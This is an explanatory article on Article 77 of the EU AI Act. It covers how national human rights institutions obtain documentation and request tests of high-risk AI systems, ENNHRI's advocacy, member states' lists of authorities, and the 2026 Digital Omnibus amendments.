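# ENNHRI and Article 77 of the EU AI Act: national human rights institutions as fundamental-rights authorities

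## The AI Act, national human rights institutions and ENNHRI

Article 77 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act lets certain national public bodies obtain the documents that the Act requires companies to keep about high-risk AI systems. If the documents are not enough to establish whether fundamental-rights law was breached, these bodies can ask a regulator to organise a test. Some member states have named their national human rights institution (NHRI) as one of these bodies. An NHRI is an independent state body, set up by constitution or law, that promotes and protects human rights. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI) pressed for stronger oversight while the EU negotiated the Act, and got part of what it wanted.

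### A product-safety law with a second aim

The AI Act regulates AI systems largely as products. Anyone who builds a high-risk system must meet technical requirements, document how the system meets them, and put it through a conformity assessment before it reaches the market. National regulators then monitor the market and can order a system to be withdrawn or recalled, as they would a faulty toy.

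The legal basis fits that design. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to its 2021 proposal relies mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the internal-market clause, and gives the smooth working of that market as the primary objective. Some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and the Commission wanted to avoid differing national laws. The proposal also aimed to ensure that AI systems respect existing law on fundamental rights and to improve enforcement of that law. In its text for the 2026 amendments, the Council of the European Union still describes the Act as serving the internal market "while ensuring a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights".

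The Act's strictest duties short of a ban fall on high-risk systems, and a system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a machine or a medical device. Or it may serve one of the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometric identification, school admissions, hiring, credit scoring, policing, border control and the courts. Article 77 concerns only the Annex III uses. (The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records.)

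Under the AI Act, a software firm that sells a tool for ranking job applicants is the provider, and a supermarket chain that uses the tool to hire staff is the deployer. The market surveillance authority is the national regulator that checks whether the tool complies with the Act and takes action if it does not.

That regulator can establish whether the provider's technical file is complete. Whether the supermarket unlawfully turned someone down because of her ethnic origin is a question of equality law, which concerns how a system affects people when it is used. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, made this point in *Ensuring European AI that Protects and Promotes Equality for All* (2023). Other public bodies already enforce equality and data protection law, and the Act does not change their roles. According to Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2025), in the legal commentary chapter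 *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*, the provision sets out what those bodies may do under the Act. In practice, it gives them access to the product-safety documentation.

### What a national human rights institution is

Three kinds of public body could plausibly use such a power, and EU law treats them very differently.

Data protection authorities have the strongest legal basis. The EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights both require independent data protection supervision, and the General Data Protection Regulation gives the authorities extensive powers to investigate. Equality bodies have the next strongest, since EU directives oblige every member state to designate at least one to promote equal treatment and assist victims of discrimination. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler note, however, that the older directives did not specify any investigatory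 powers. Sweden's Equality Ombudsman can obtain information about the use of AI, but Equinet reported in 2023 that some other member states had given their equality bodies no power to access information. Two 2024 directives have since set minimum standards for equality bodies.

NHRIs have the broadest remit, human rights as a whole, but the weakest basis in EU law, which does not require member states to have one. Their common standard is the Paris Principles, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1993. The Principles call for a broad mandate laid down in law, independence from government, a membership that reflects society, and enough funding to work freely. They also say that an institution should be able to obtain any information and documents it needs to assess situations within its competence. Article 77 therefore gives NHRIs something close to this recommended access for one class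 of AI systems.

A committee of the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions grades each institution against the Principles, giving A status for full compliance and B status for partial compliance. It reviews A-status institutions every five years, and they can speak in their own right at the UN Human Rights Council. The grade is good evidence of independence, but it does not measure whether an institution has staff who can understand a machine-learning system's technical documentation.

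Within those standards NHRIs vary a great deal:

- Portugal's is an ombudsman, an office whose core work is handling complaints against public authorities. The Portuguese Ombudsman's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a short notice, reports that the office belongs to ENNHRI's working group on AI in its capacity as an NHRI.
- Ireland has a commission, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), which is both NHRI and equality body. IHREC's *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment on EU Interpretative Note* accordingly argues for usable Article 77 powers on behalf of both kinds of institution.
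- The Dutch NHRI is an institute that does research and advises, and it also gives opinions on discrimination complaints. It made digitalisation a core topic of its plan for 2020–2023, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (2025) has published an overview of fundamental-rights protection in the AI Act for regulators and policymakers.

In France, the NHRI is an advisory commission, the CNCDH, while a separate Defender of Rights handles discrimination cases. The same accreditation can therefore cover both a body that investigates hundreds of individual complaints and one that mostly writes opinions for the government. A power to demand documents is more useful to a body that investigates complaints, because it can use the documents in its existing casework.

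### ENNHRI and Equinet

ENNHRI brings together NHRIs from across Europe, inside and outside the EU. Equinet does the same for equality bodies, and some institutions, including IHREC, belong to both. The two networks say that together they cover over 60 independent national authorities in over 40 European states. The EU has only 27 members, so for many of these authorities the AI Act is not domestic law.

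ENNHRI's work is coordination and advocacy. It writes joint positions, runs the working group on AI, briefs members on what new EU laws will mean for them, and compiles their national reports into a yearly survey. ENNHRI's *State of the rule of law in Europe* (2026), the seventh such survey for the EU, reports that NHRIs took up new mandates under EU law in 2025.

ENNHRI has no powers under Article 77. Those powers belong to national bodies, and only a member state can add a body to its list. ENNHRI cannot demand a document from a provider or order a test on a member's behalf, and it cannot make a government fund or designate an institution. It influenced the Act by persuading the institutions that wrote it.

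### From Article 64 to Article 77

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already contained the core of the provision, so neither network had to campaign for its inclusion. Article 64 of the proposal, titled "Access to data and documentation", covered two sets of bodies. Its first two paragraphs gave market surveillance authorities access to a provider's training data and, where necessary, to source code. The remaining four let national bodies that supervise or enforce EU fundamental-rights law request documentation, required member states to list those bodies, provided for testing on request, and imposed confidentiality.

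The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, revised the article in its negotiating position of late 2022, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). It retitled the article "Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights" and moved the two paragraphs on regulators' access into the preceding article, so the remaining text concerned only rights bodies. It also inserted "including the right to non-discrimination" after the reference to fundamental rights.

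The Council gave no explicit reason for either change. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler infer that it wanted a clear line between market surveillance authorities and everyone else. The second change puzzles them more, since high-risk AI can damage many rights and the text singles out one. They guess that the Council wanted to make sure equality bodies got the power, given how little EU law had equipped them to investigate. This seems plausible, but the result is awkward for NHRIs. The accompanying recital, now number 157, names equality bodies and data protection authorities but not NHRIs, which leaves each member state to decide whether they belong.

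The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 and barely changed the power to request documents. It made more ambitious changes to the next article, which covers what happens when a regulator finds that a system presents a risk. The Commission's proposal required the regulator to "inform" the rights bodies. Parliament wanted it to "immediately inform and fully cooperate with" them, and wanted the rights bodies themselves to be able to order corrective action.

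In July 2023, as the three institutions were about to negotiate the final text in closed talks known as trilogues, Equinet compared the Council's and Parliament's versions and proposed a third. It said that documentation should come "in accessible language and format", and that access should depend on whether a body needs it "for effectively fulfilling" its mandate. Equinet argued that too much highly technical material can prevent an equality body from working out whether a system discriminates, just as too little can.

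Both phrases appear in Article 77 as the EU adopted it in 2024, but neither the Council's nor Parliament's version of the article contained them. The wording is so close to Equinet's draft that the draft is the most likely source, though no public record of the negotiations confirms this. However, the final text keeps the condition that a body act "within the limits of [its] jurisdiction", which Equinet had dropped. Equinet had also wanted unclear documentation to count as a ground for requesting a test, but under the final text only insufficient documentation does. This leaves room to argue about whether unintelligible documentation is insufficient.

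### What ENNHRI asked for, and what the Act gave

In its 2023 Common Position, ENNHRI welcomed the coming AI Act as ambitious and as having the potential to protect fundamental rights better, and recommended ways to realise that potential. Earlier that year, ENNHRI and Equinet (2023) had found the safeguards in the Council of Europe's draft convention on AI insufficient and suggested improvements borrowed from the proposed AI Act.

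In November the two networks issued a sharper joint statement because, Equinet explained, the trilogues had partly fallen short on equality and fundamental rights. A short version was titled *Ensuring strong equality and fundamental rights safeguards in the political agreement* (2023). The statement called for bans on predictive policing and several biometric uses. Its other demands, about who would oversee the Act and with what tools, had mixed results.

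The networks did fairly well on cooperation at national level. They wanted regulators to work closely with NHRIs and equality bodies, and Article 79 of the final Act requires a market surveillance authority that identifies a risk to fundamental rights to "inform and fully cooperate with" the Article 77 authorities. This is Parliament's wording without "immediately". Parliament had adopted it months before the joint statement, so the networks can claim at most to have helped defend it. Parliament and Equinet had also wanted rights bodies to share the power to order corrective action, but it stayed with the market surveillance authority.

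The outcome on complaints is harder to judge. Victims of a discriminatory algorithm often do not know that one was involved, so Equinet and ENNHRI asked that their members be explicitly allowed to complain in their own name, without an identifiable victim. Article 85 lets "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority. That wording does not require a victim, and most NHRIs could probably rely on it. But the article does not name NHRIs, and it closely follows what the Council had already proposed in 2022. It also does not let them complain to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models. Collective redress remained tied to consumer law, which the networks had called inadequate for fundamental rights.

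The networks also backed Parliament's plan to make public and private deployers assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it, with input from NHRIs and equality bodies. The assessments would give those bodies evidence of harm from the system's use, which a provider's technical file may lack. The final duty is narrower, covering public authorities and systems that evaluate creditworthiness or set insurance prices, as a summary of the Act published with *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains. It also covers private providers of public services. It generally doesn't cover a private employer using a hiring tool, and nobody has to consult an NHRI. After the Act entered into force, ENNHRI (2025) issued a statement on making the assessments effective.

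Two of the networks' other requests failed. The first was for access to the technical documentation that the AI Office collects on general-purpose models, together with a duty on the Office to notify and cooperate with rights bodies. Article 77 covers only high-risk systems. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler also regret this limit, because general-purpose models can endanger rights too. The second request was for every system with a use listed in Annex III to count as high-risk, as the Commission had first proposed. Both the Council and Parliament wanted an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk. The final Act lets providers decide whether their systems qualify, but they must document and register that decision. A provider that underestimates the risk can therefore keep its system outside Article 77 until a regulator disagrees.

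The joint statement also said, in one sentence, that cooperation would require resources for equality bodies and NHRIs. Article 70 of the Act requires member states to give their market surveillance authorities adequate staff, funding and equipment, but it does not require them to do the same for the bodies they list under Article 77.

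## Which bodies count, and how many human rights institutions were named

Each member state draws up its own list of Article 77 authorities, but the Act sets the test for inclusion. As adopted in 2024, Article 77(1) covers national public bodies that "supervise or enforce" obligations under Union law protecting fundamental rights, in relation to the use of Annex III systems. An unofficial online copy of the amended *Article 77* shows that the Digital Omnibus kept the words "supervise or enforce" but dropped Annex III from that sentence. The test is therefore still much the same as when the 2024 lists were drawn up.

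### Two readings of the test

The difficult words are "under Union law", and Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler set out two ways to read them.

On the narrow reading, only bodies with a basis in EU law qualify, mostly data protection authorities and equality bodies. If the Council added the reference to non-discrimination to cover equality bodies, Article 77 seems intended for bodies that EU law already requires. Bodies that exist only under national law would fall outside it, so most NHRIs would qualify only if they were also equality bodies.

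The broad reading starts from the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which member states must respect whenever they implement EU law. Duties to protect fundamental rights therefore exist whether or not a directive sets up a body to supervise them, and any public body responsible for safeguarding a Charter right could qualify. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler give the example of consumer protection authorities, which are created by national law but protect consumers as the Charter requires. They think this reading fits better with the Act's stated purpose of protecting Charter rights. The wording also supports it, since "under Union law" describes the obligations and not the body that supervises them. The weakness is that the Charter covers so much, from human dignity to good administration, that almost any public office could claim to guard some part of it.

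The Commission's staff tried to settle the matter in an interpretative note for member states. Bertuzzi (2024), *European Commission clarifies fundamental rights supervisors’ role under EU’s AI Act*, reported on the note on 14 October 2024, less than three weeks before the lists were due. The full text is in an annex to a Greek study by Lamprini Gyftokosta of the digital-rights group Homo Digitalis, Γυφτοκώστα (2025), *Αρχές για τα θεμελιώδη δικαιώματα άρθρου 77 του Κανονισμού για την ΤΝ*. The note is staff guidance, not law, but it is the closest thing to an official answer.

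It bases the test mainly on a body's powers. A body supervises if it can check whether others observe the law, for example by requesting information on its own initiative or after a complaint. It enforces if it can take measures such as imposing sanctions or ordering compliance. Either power is enough, but "mere advisory functions do not qualify as supervisory powers". A body also does not qualify just because fundamental-rights law binds it, which removes the main worry about the broad reading. Private consumer advice centres are excluded because they are not public bodies. Courts are also excluded, since they can already order the production of evidence and the conditions in Article 77 would only restrict them.

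The note is less consistent about where the mandate must come from. The Commission's staff wrote that it "should be derived from Union legislation", which suggests the narrow reading. But they also listed nine types of body they expected to qualify, including ombudsman institutions, which those equality and data protection laws do not require. NHRIs are on the list too, but only "when mandated to supervise the implementation of human rights legislation and conduct investigations", and no other type has a condition attached. So A status under the Paris Principles is not enough to qualify an NHRI, and the staff would want to know whether it can investigate.

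### A regulator, an ombudsman and an advisory commission

Greece shows how the test works in practice because the bodies on its list have very different powers. According to DataGuidance's *Greece*, the four bodies are the data protection authority, the Ombudsman, the communications privacy authority and the National Commission for Human Rights, which is the country's NHRI.

The data protection authority counts under any reading of Article 77, because EU law requires every member state to have one. It can inspect premises without notice, seize documents and fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The only complication is that a state may also make its data protection authority a market surveillance authority for some AI systems. The Commission's staff wrote that such a body should keep the two functions separate. It would still need Article 77 to use documents from its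 market surveillance work in a data protection investigation.

The Greek Ombudsman can open an inquiry without a complaint, demand documents from public services, inspect their offices and call witnesses. It cannot issue binding decisions, but the Commission's definition of supervision doesn't require them. Under the narrow reading, the office would probably qualify only for its work on equal treatment, because its general mandate comes from the Greek constitution and a national statute. Equal treatment is also the area where it can examine private employers.

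Greece's National Commission for Human Rights is the hardest case. Greek law describes it as an independent advisory body. It writes opinions and studies, cannot impose sanctions and, in Gyftokosta's account, does not handle complaints. The narrow reading would exclude it, and the European Commission's rule about advisory functions appears to as well. But the Greek body can also carry out on-site investigations and request documents from public services and private parties, which is arguably enough to count as supervision, and Greece evidently thought so. An institute that only did research and gave advice would not qualify.

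Article 77 is meant to give bodies investigatory power, but a body must already have some to qualify. Gyftokosta concludes that the article does not widen the Greek commission's powers at all.

### Whether a body needs to be on the list

Digital Austria's *Article 77 AI Act* sets out the Austrian government's view that the provision cannot create new authorities. It gives existing ones an additional, optional right to information. Their supervisory powers must come from national law, and they can act only in areas where they already had a legal basis. A consumer protection body, for instance, cannot use Article 77 to take up a labour-law case. Organisations that believe they qualify can write to the Chancellery with their legal basis, and officials will add them to the list after a review.

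The Commission's staff took a compatible view, writing that the Article 77 powers "stem directly from the AI Act", so no national law has to confer them, and that states should list bodies that already exist. A body therefore gets its mandate from national law and its right of access from the AI Act, and the list is a public record of which bodies have that right.

If that is right, a body that meets the test in Article 77(1) has the power even if its government forgot to list it. The wording of the Act supports this, because the provisions on testing and on cooperation with market surveillance authorities refer to the bodies described in Article 77(1), not to the list in Article 77(2).

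Latvia's Article 77 list has a single entry, its Ombudsman, as the Future of Life Institute recorded in June 2026. Latvia's data protection authority clearly meets the test but isn't listed. Hungary listed only its data protection authority and left out its Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, which is both an equality body and the country's NHRI. Both omitted bodies have a good legal argument that they hold Article 77 powers anyway. But a regulator that receives a request will check the list first, so an unlisted body may have to argue its case before it sees any documents.

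A body could also be listed without meeting the test. If listing only records a power, that body does not gain the power by being listed, and someone who wants to withhold documents could object on that ground. Advisory NHRIs would be the most exposed to that objection.

### Why the lists differ so much in length

Member states had until 2 November 2024 to publish their lists. Ireland published its list two days early (Law Society of Ireland, *Nine bodies to supervise EU’s AI Act*), and Greece was ten days late (Homo Digitalis, *List of national authorities protecting fundamental rights*, 2024). By 2 May 2025, Gyftokosta counted 210 authorities in 25 states. Italy and Hungary had still listed none, and a Commission spokesperson told Kroet that the Commission was in contact with both (*Italy and Hungary fail to appoint fundamental rights bodies under AI Act*, 2025). Gyftokosta calls listing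 a choice for each state, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's wording that each state "shall" do it, but she is right that neither country faced a penalty.

All 27 states had lists of fundamental-rights bodies by 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's tracker. Only nine had by then appointed both regulators the Act requires, a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. The tracker's figures add up to 213 bodies, with a median of seven per state. Austria, Belgium, Germany and Spain account for 79 of them.

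In May 2025, Spain had 22 entries, Portugal 14, Bulgaria and Ireland nine each, Greece four and Slovakia two.

The first is regional government. Spain's list, published by its AI supervisory agency, AESIA, in *Authorities protecting fundamental rights*, includes the national ombudsman (the Defensor del Pueblo), regional ombudsmen for Andalusia, Navarre and the Canary Islands, and consumer directorates for Murcia and for Castile and León. Gyftokosta likewise attributes the long Belgian, German and Spanish lists to how those countries organise their administration, not to greater respect for rights.

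States also divide the same work differently. The Greek Ombudsman, which deals with maladministration, equal treatment, children's rights and the prevention of torture, is a single entry on the Greek list. Ireland lists its Ombudsman, Ombudsman for Children, Ombudsman for the Defence Forces and IHREC separately.

Some governments interpret "fundamental rights" more broadly than others. Ireland listed its Environmental Protection Agency and its electoral commission. The first entry in Portugal's *List of entities overseeing the protection of fundamental rights under Article 77* is the communications regulator. Spain listed Asturias's Directorate-General of Digital Strategy and Artificial Intelligence, which, judging by its name, seems more likely to promote AI than to supervise compliance with rights law.

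A long list of authorities is therefore poor evidence of strong protection, and may make it harder to know who should act. Gyftokosta gives the example of a Greek plan, announced in April 2025, to use AI to translate court documents and transcribe witness testimony. If the system counts as high-risk, which she thinks likely, the data protection authority could ask about the recordings, the Ombudsman about equal access to justice, the NHRI about fair trials and the privacy authority about the security of communications. The Act does not specify which of the four should open the inquiry or who decides which rights are at stake.

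### FRA's count of 12

The best-known figure for NHRIs comes from the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). Its *NHRI Accreditation Status and Mandates* (2025) reports that 12 of the bodies that replied to FRA's questions had been "formally identified" under the AI Act.

FRA sent questionnaires to 34 institutions between November 2024 and January 2025. All responded, but some skipped sections. Three were in Albania, North Macedonia and Serbia, which are candidates for EU membership and had no list to draw up, so the 12 are best read as a share of the 31 respondents inside the EU. Italy has no NHRI, so a national liaison officer answered instead. The 12 are also self-reports, from a period when FRA described the situation as "still uncertain for many NHRIs and equality bodies".

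FRA refers readers to a table for the names, but the table's AI Act column marks only ten institutions. They are the NHRIs of Austria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Greece, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Spain, and Finland's Parliamentary Ombudsman. FRA doesn't explain the difference.

National lists suggest that the missing two may be the Irish and Bulgarian institutions. Ireland's list includes IHREC, which FRA's table leaves blank. Ireland published its list a month before the table's reference date of 1 December 2024, so timing can't explain the blank. Kroet reported in May 2025 that Bulgaria's list includes its Ombudsman, which the table also leaves blank. Adding both would give 12, but this is a guess. The Irish case does show that a blank in the table doesn't prove that a government left an institution out.

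FRA described the 12 as "AI oversight bodies" in a news item about the update. That overstates their role, since market surveillance authorities supervise compliance with the AI Act itself.

Gyftokosta found human rights institutions on the lists of only seven states, an even lower figure. But she counted ombudsmen as a separate type, present in 18 states, and many ombudsmen are also their country's NHRI. The two counts do not conflict because they measure different things.

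### A minimum of 13

The main published sources give no exact current count of the NHRIs named as Article 77 authorities. FRA's *The contribution of national fundamental rights bodies* (2026), submitted to the Commission that June, still cites the 2025 update for NHRI mandates. The Future of Life Institute gives the length of each country's list in June 2026 but names the bodies only for Latvia and Hungary. ENNHRI and Equinet described their members as designated Article 77 authorities in a joint statement of March 2026 but gave no number. The Dutch NHRI, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, sent that statement to the senate with its *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026).

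The ten institutions in FRA's table, plus those of Ireland, Bulgaria and Latvia, give a minimum of 13, each in a different state. This assumes that no government has since removed one of the ten. A second source confirms the entries for Austria, Cyprus, Greece and Spain; for Cyprus, that source is Mondaq's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). FRA is the only source for the other six.

| State | NHRI | Mandate, according to FRA | Evidence of listing |
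|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Ombudsman Board | Ombudsman | FRA; Digital Austria |
| Bulgaria | Ombudsman | Ombudsman | Kroet |
| Croatia | Ombudswoman | Ombudsman and equality body | FRA |
| Cyprus | Commissioner for Administration and the Protection of Human Rights | Ombudsman and equality body | FRA; Mondaq |
| Czechia | Public Defender of Rights | Ombudsman and equality body | FRA |
| Denmark | Institute for Human Rights | Equality body | FRA |
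| Finland | Parliamentary Ombudsman | Ombudsman and equality body | FRA |
| Greece | National Commission for Human Rights | Neither | FRA; DataGuidance |
| Ireland | IHREC | Equality body | Law Society of Ireland |
| Latvia | Ombudsman's Office | Ombudsman and equality body | Future of Life Institute |
| Lithuania | Seimas Ombudsperson's Office | Ombudsman | FRA |
| Netherlands | Institute for Human Rights | Equality body | FRA |
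| Spain | Defensor del Pueblo | Ombudsman | FRA; AESIA |

Twelve of the 13 institutions have A status, and the Czech Public Defender has no accreditation. All but Greece's commission are ombudsmen, equality bodies or both. This roughly fits the Commission's test, since ombudsmen and equality bodies are the NHRIs most likely to investigate. The narrow reading doesn't fit the lists well. Eight of the 13 could qualify under it as equality bodies, but the Austrian, Greek and Spanish governments listed institutions that have none of the mandates under EU equality, returns or trafficking law that FRA tracks.

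That leaves nine A-status institutions in the EU with no evidence of a listing. Five have neither an ombudsman nor an equality mandate: France's CNCDH, the German Institute for Human Rights, Luxembourg's Consultative Human Rights Commission, the Swedish Institute for Human Rights and the Finnish Human Rights Centre. The European Commission's condition on investigations would explain their absence, though the example of Greece's national human rights commission shows that a government could have decided otherwise.

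The test does not explain the absence of the other four, which are Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights, the Portuguese Ombudsman and Slovenia's Human Rights Ombudsman. All four handle complaints against public authorities, and the Estonian and Polish offices are also equality bodies. Either their governments did not name them, or FRA's table omits them, as it does IHREC.

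## What an Article 77 authority can request

According to ENNHRI (2025), governments had listed at least 15 NHRIs under Article 77 by April 2025: the 13 in the table above and those of Belgium and Malta. Each can request information about AI systems, but under the Digital Omnibus it has to ask the market surveillance authority rather than the company.

### The 2024 and 2026 texts

The Omnibus rewrote paragraph 1 and added paragraphs 1a and 1b. It did not change the paragraphs on lists, testing and confidentiality. The table compares the 2024 wording of *Article 77* with the amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

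| | 2024 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask | Not specified; the body had to inform the market surveillance authority of its request | The "relevant market surveillance authority" |
| Which systems | High-risk systems with an Annex III use | No limit in paragraph 1 |
| What | "any documentation" created or maintained under the Act | "any information or documentation" created or maintained under the Act |
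| Form | "accessible language and format" | "accessible language and machine-readable format by electronic means" |
| Condition | Necessary for the body's mandate, within its jurisdiction | The same |
| Regulator's duty | None for documents | To grant access "without undue delay", asking the provider or deployer where necessary (1a) |
| Cooperation | No general duty in the article | Close cooperation and mutual assistance (1b) |

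A request can cover documents that the market surveillance authority does not already have, because paragraph 1a requires that authority to seek them from the provider or deployer where necessary. The new paragraph 1 is less clear. Its clumsy reference to documents "created or maintained from the relevant market surveillance authority" could mean only those the authority already has. Recital 36 of the Omnibus confirms that requests go to the market surveillance authority.

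No authority could use the older, more direct route, because the Omnibus changed Article 77 six days before it began to apply on 2 August 2026. But recital 36 preserves any power a body has under other EU or national law to demand information directly from companies. Greece's National Commission for Human Rights, for example, can still request documents from private parties under Greek law. The new route matters most to institutions without such a power.

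The relevant regulator depends on the system. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler note that it may be the data protection authority for AI in policing, border control and the courts. The Omnibus put the Commission's AI Office in charge of some systems, including many that run on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group and those embedded in very large online platforms. The AI Office has the responsibilities of a market surveillance authority for these systems, so an NHRI would presumably have to send its request there.

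Paragraph 1 no longer refers to Annex III, so an NHRI can now ask about high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, though not machinery, which the Omnibus moved to a group of products to which Article 77 does not apply. The change also lets it ask about a system that the provider considers exempt from the high-risk rules. It can request the provider's written reasons for claiming the exemption, since they are documentation created under the Act.

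It is less clear whether NHRIs can now see the technical documentation on general-purpose models, which ENNHRI and Equinet had wanted them to have since 2023. Paragraph 1 no longer mentions high-risk systems, so its wording could cover this documentation. But the AI Office collects it as the supervisor of the models, a separate role from market surveillance, and could refuse access on that ground.

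"Information" is broader than "documentation" and probably includes a regulator's own findings and the incident reports it receives, as well as the provider's files. The new wording on machine-readable formats would make it much easier to analyse thousands of hiring decisions, but a lawyer may find a machine-readable technical file no easier to understand than a PDF. The requirement of accessible language remains, and an NHRI would have to rely on it to get an explanation.

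Under paragraph 1b, a regulator that learns of possible discrimination should share what the NHRI needs, and the NHRI should help the regulator in return. ENNHRI and Equinet supported cooperation in principle but objected to the new route and this duty, mainly out of concern for their members' independence and resources.

### From the request to the documents

To make a request under paragraph 1, an NHRI must need the information for its mandate, but it doesn't have to suspect a breach of the law. A complaint would normally be enough, and so should an inquiry the NHRI opened itself, if national law allows that. The request must also fall within the NHRI's jurisdiction, which can be a stricter limit. An ombudsman who supervises only public bodies could ask about a welfare office's fraud-detection system but not about a bank's credit-scoring tool.

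The Act will generate several kinds of record about high-risk systems:

- The technical documentation comes from the provider, who has to draw it up before the system goes on the market.
- Logs are automatic records of events while the system runs.
- Providers must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting bias, so their files should show what they checked and what they found.
- A deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment, where the Act requires one, has to identify the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

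The last of these may be the most useful to an NHRI because it concerns people rather than software. ENNHRI asked the Commission to have the main findings published in public registers, since it is hard for people to challenge a decision without knowing how the system may have harmed them. If a deployer does not publish its assessment, an NHRI can request it through the regulator.

An NHRI also has to know that a system exists. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler point out that providers must report certain problems to market surveillance authorities but have no duty to report them to Article 77 authorities, which may leave the new powers largely hypothetical. The EU database of high-risk systems should help. The Commission had proposed that providers who claim an exemption no longer register their systems there. ENNHRI and Equinet opposed this, and the final Omnibus kept registration but reduced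 the details that providers must enter. Article 77 authorities have no direct access to the restricted sections of the database.

Article 78 requires an NHRI to keep confidential anything it obtains under Article 77. The rule is meant to protect intellectual property, among other things, but Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler warn that it could stop an authority from sharing important information with civil society. For instance, an NHRI could use a technical file to decide whether to pursue a case but be unable to give the file to the complainant.

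### Asking for a test

If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has breached EU fundamental-rights law, the NHRI can make a "reasoned request" for the regulator to test the system. The NHRI must read the documents first and explain why they are insufficient. The regulator then "shall organise" the test within a reasonable time and with the NHRI's close involvement. Under this wording, the regulator has no general discretion to refuse, though it could argue that the documents are sufficient.

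Paragraph 3 does not limit the type of test. It does not refer to the Act's rules on testing in real-world conditions, and Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler infer from this that an authority can request any kind of technical test, though they suspect the omission was an oversight. The omission helps NHRIs because the best test depends on the right at stake. However, authorities can request tests only of high-risk systems, even though paragraph 1 no longer has that limit.

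### What regulators must report unasked

Three other articles require market surveillance authorities to contact Article 77 authorities on their own initiative. Digital Austria summarises them for Austrian bodies:

- Under Article 73(7), a regulator must pass on reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems.
- Article 79(2) applies when a regulator identifies a risk to fundamental rights. It must inform the Article 77 authorities and cooperate with them.
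- Article 82(1) covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still pose a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The regulator must consult the relevant authorities.

The first duty is narrower than the Austrian summary suggests. In the text ENNHRI quotes, Article 73(7) covers only infringements of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights, one of the four kinds of serious incident defined in the Act. The other kinds include deaths, damage to critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A regulator would not have to tell an NHRI about a death unless the incident also involved such an infringement.

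This reporting also depends on someone recognising an infringement of rights. A crash is obvious, but a provider may never notice that its hiring tool disadvantages older people.

### An invented hiring case

Suppose in 2029 a retailer uses a hiring tool that first went on sale in 2028. The tool shortlists 125 of 500 younger applicants (25%) and 50 of 500 older applicants (10%). A trade union takes these figures to an NHRI that is also the national equality body.

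Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the 15-percentage-point gap. If the tool selected people from both groups at the same underlying rate, random variation would typically produce a gap of two or three points. But the two groups may differ in ways that matter for the job, so the NHRI asks the regulator for the provider's technical documentation and the logs. There is no fundamental rights impact assessment to request, because a private retailer generally does not have to carry one out.

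The technical documentation could show which parts of a job application the tool uses, what data the provider trained it on, and whether the provider ever compared results by age. If the tool learned from past hiring decisions that favoured young people, or uses the year in which someone left school, the NHRI has reason to investigate possible age discrimination.

The logs could help explain the gap if they are detailed enough. Suppose the retailer set the tool to reject anyone without a certain certificate, which 200 of the younger applicants hold but only 80 of the older ones. The tool then shortlisted 62.5% of certificate holders in each group, so the requirement accounts for the whole gap, and the NHRI could go straight to asking the retailer why the job needs the certificate. If 200 people in each group hold it, however, the certificate explains none of the gap, because the tool shortlisted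 62.5% of the younger holders and 25% of the older ones.

Even good records show only what the tool did with the applications it received. To find out what it would have done with the same application from a younger person, someone has to run it again. The regulator could take the 500 older applicants' forms, change only the details that reveal age, such as dates of birth and graduation, and rerun the tool with the same cut-off score. If the number shortlisted rises from 50 to 110, those details had reduced the number of older applicants shortlisted by 60. If it stays near 50, the scores may still depend on something associated with age, such as a long career or experience with outdated software, and the regulator would need to vary those details too.

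The provider could have run this check itself, because age is not one of the "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin and religion, that EU law protects most strictly. A similar check for ethnic bias might need special-category data, which the new Article 4a allows companies to use for that purpose only under strict safeguards and when other data is not enough.

If the test shows clear age bias, the regulator decides under the AI Act whether to fine the provider, order it to change the tool or take the tool off the market. Article 77 gives the NHRI none of these powers, so it can act on the evidence only with the powers it already has. For an equality body, that might mean issuing an opinion or supporting a court case. The NHRI must respect confidentiality when it acts.

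### The December 2025 draft note and other guidance

Article 77 sets no fixed time limits for handling requests for documents or tests, and it does not define "close involvement". In December 2025 a subgroup of the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, was due to discuss a draft revision of the interpretative note on Article 77. The day before the meeting, the Irish commission (IHREC) sent its government a letter, *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note to support compliance* (2025). The letter called parts of the draft helpful, including its broad view of access to documents, but said other parts could make the powers less useful.

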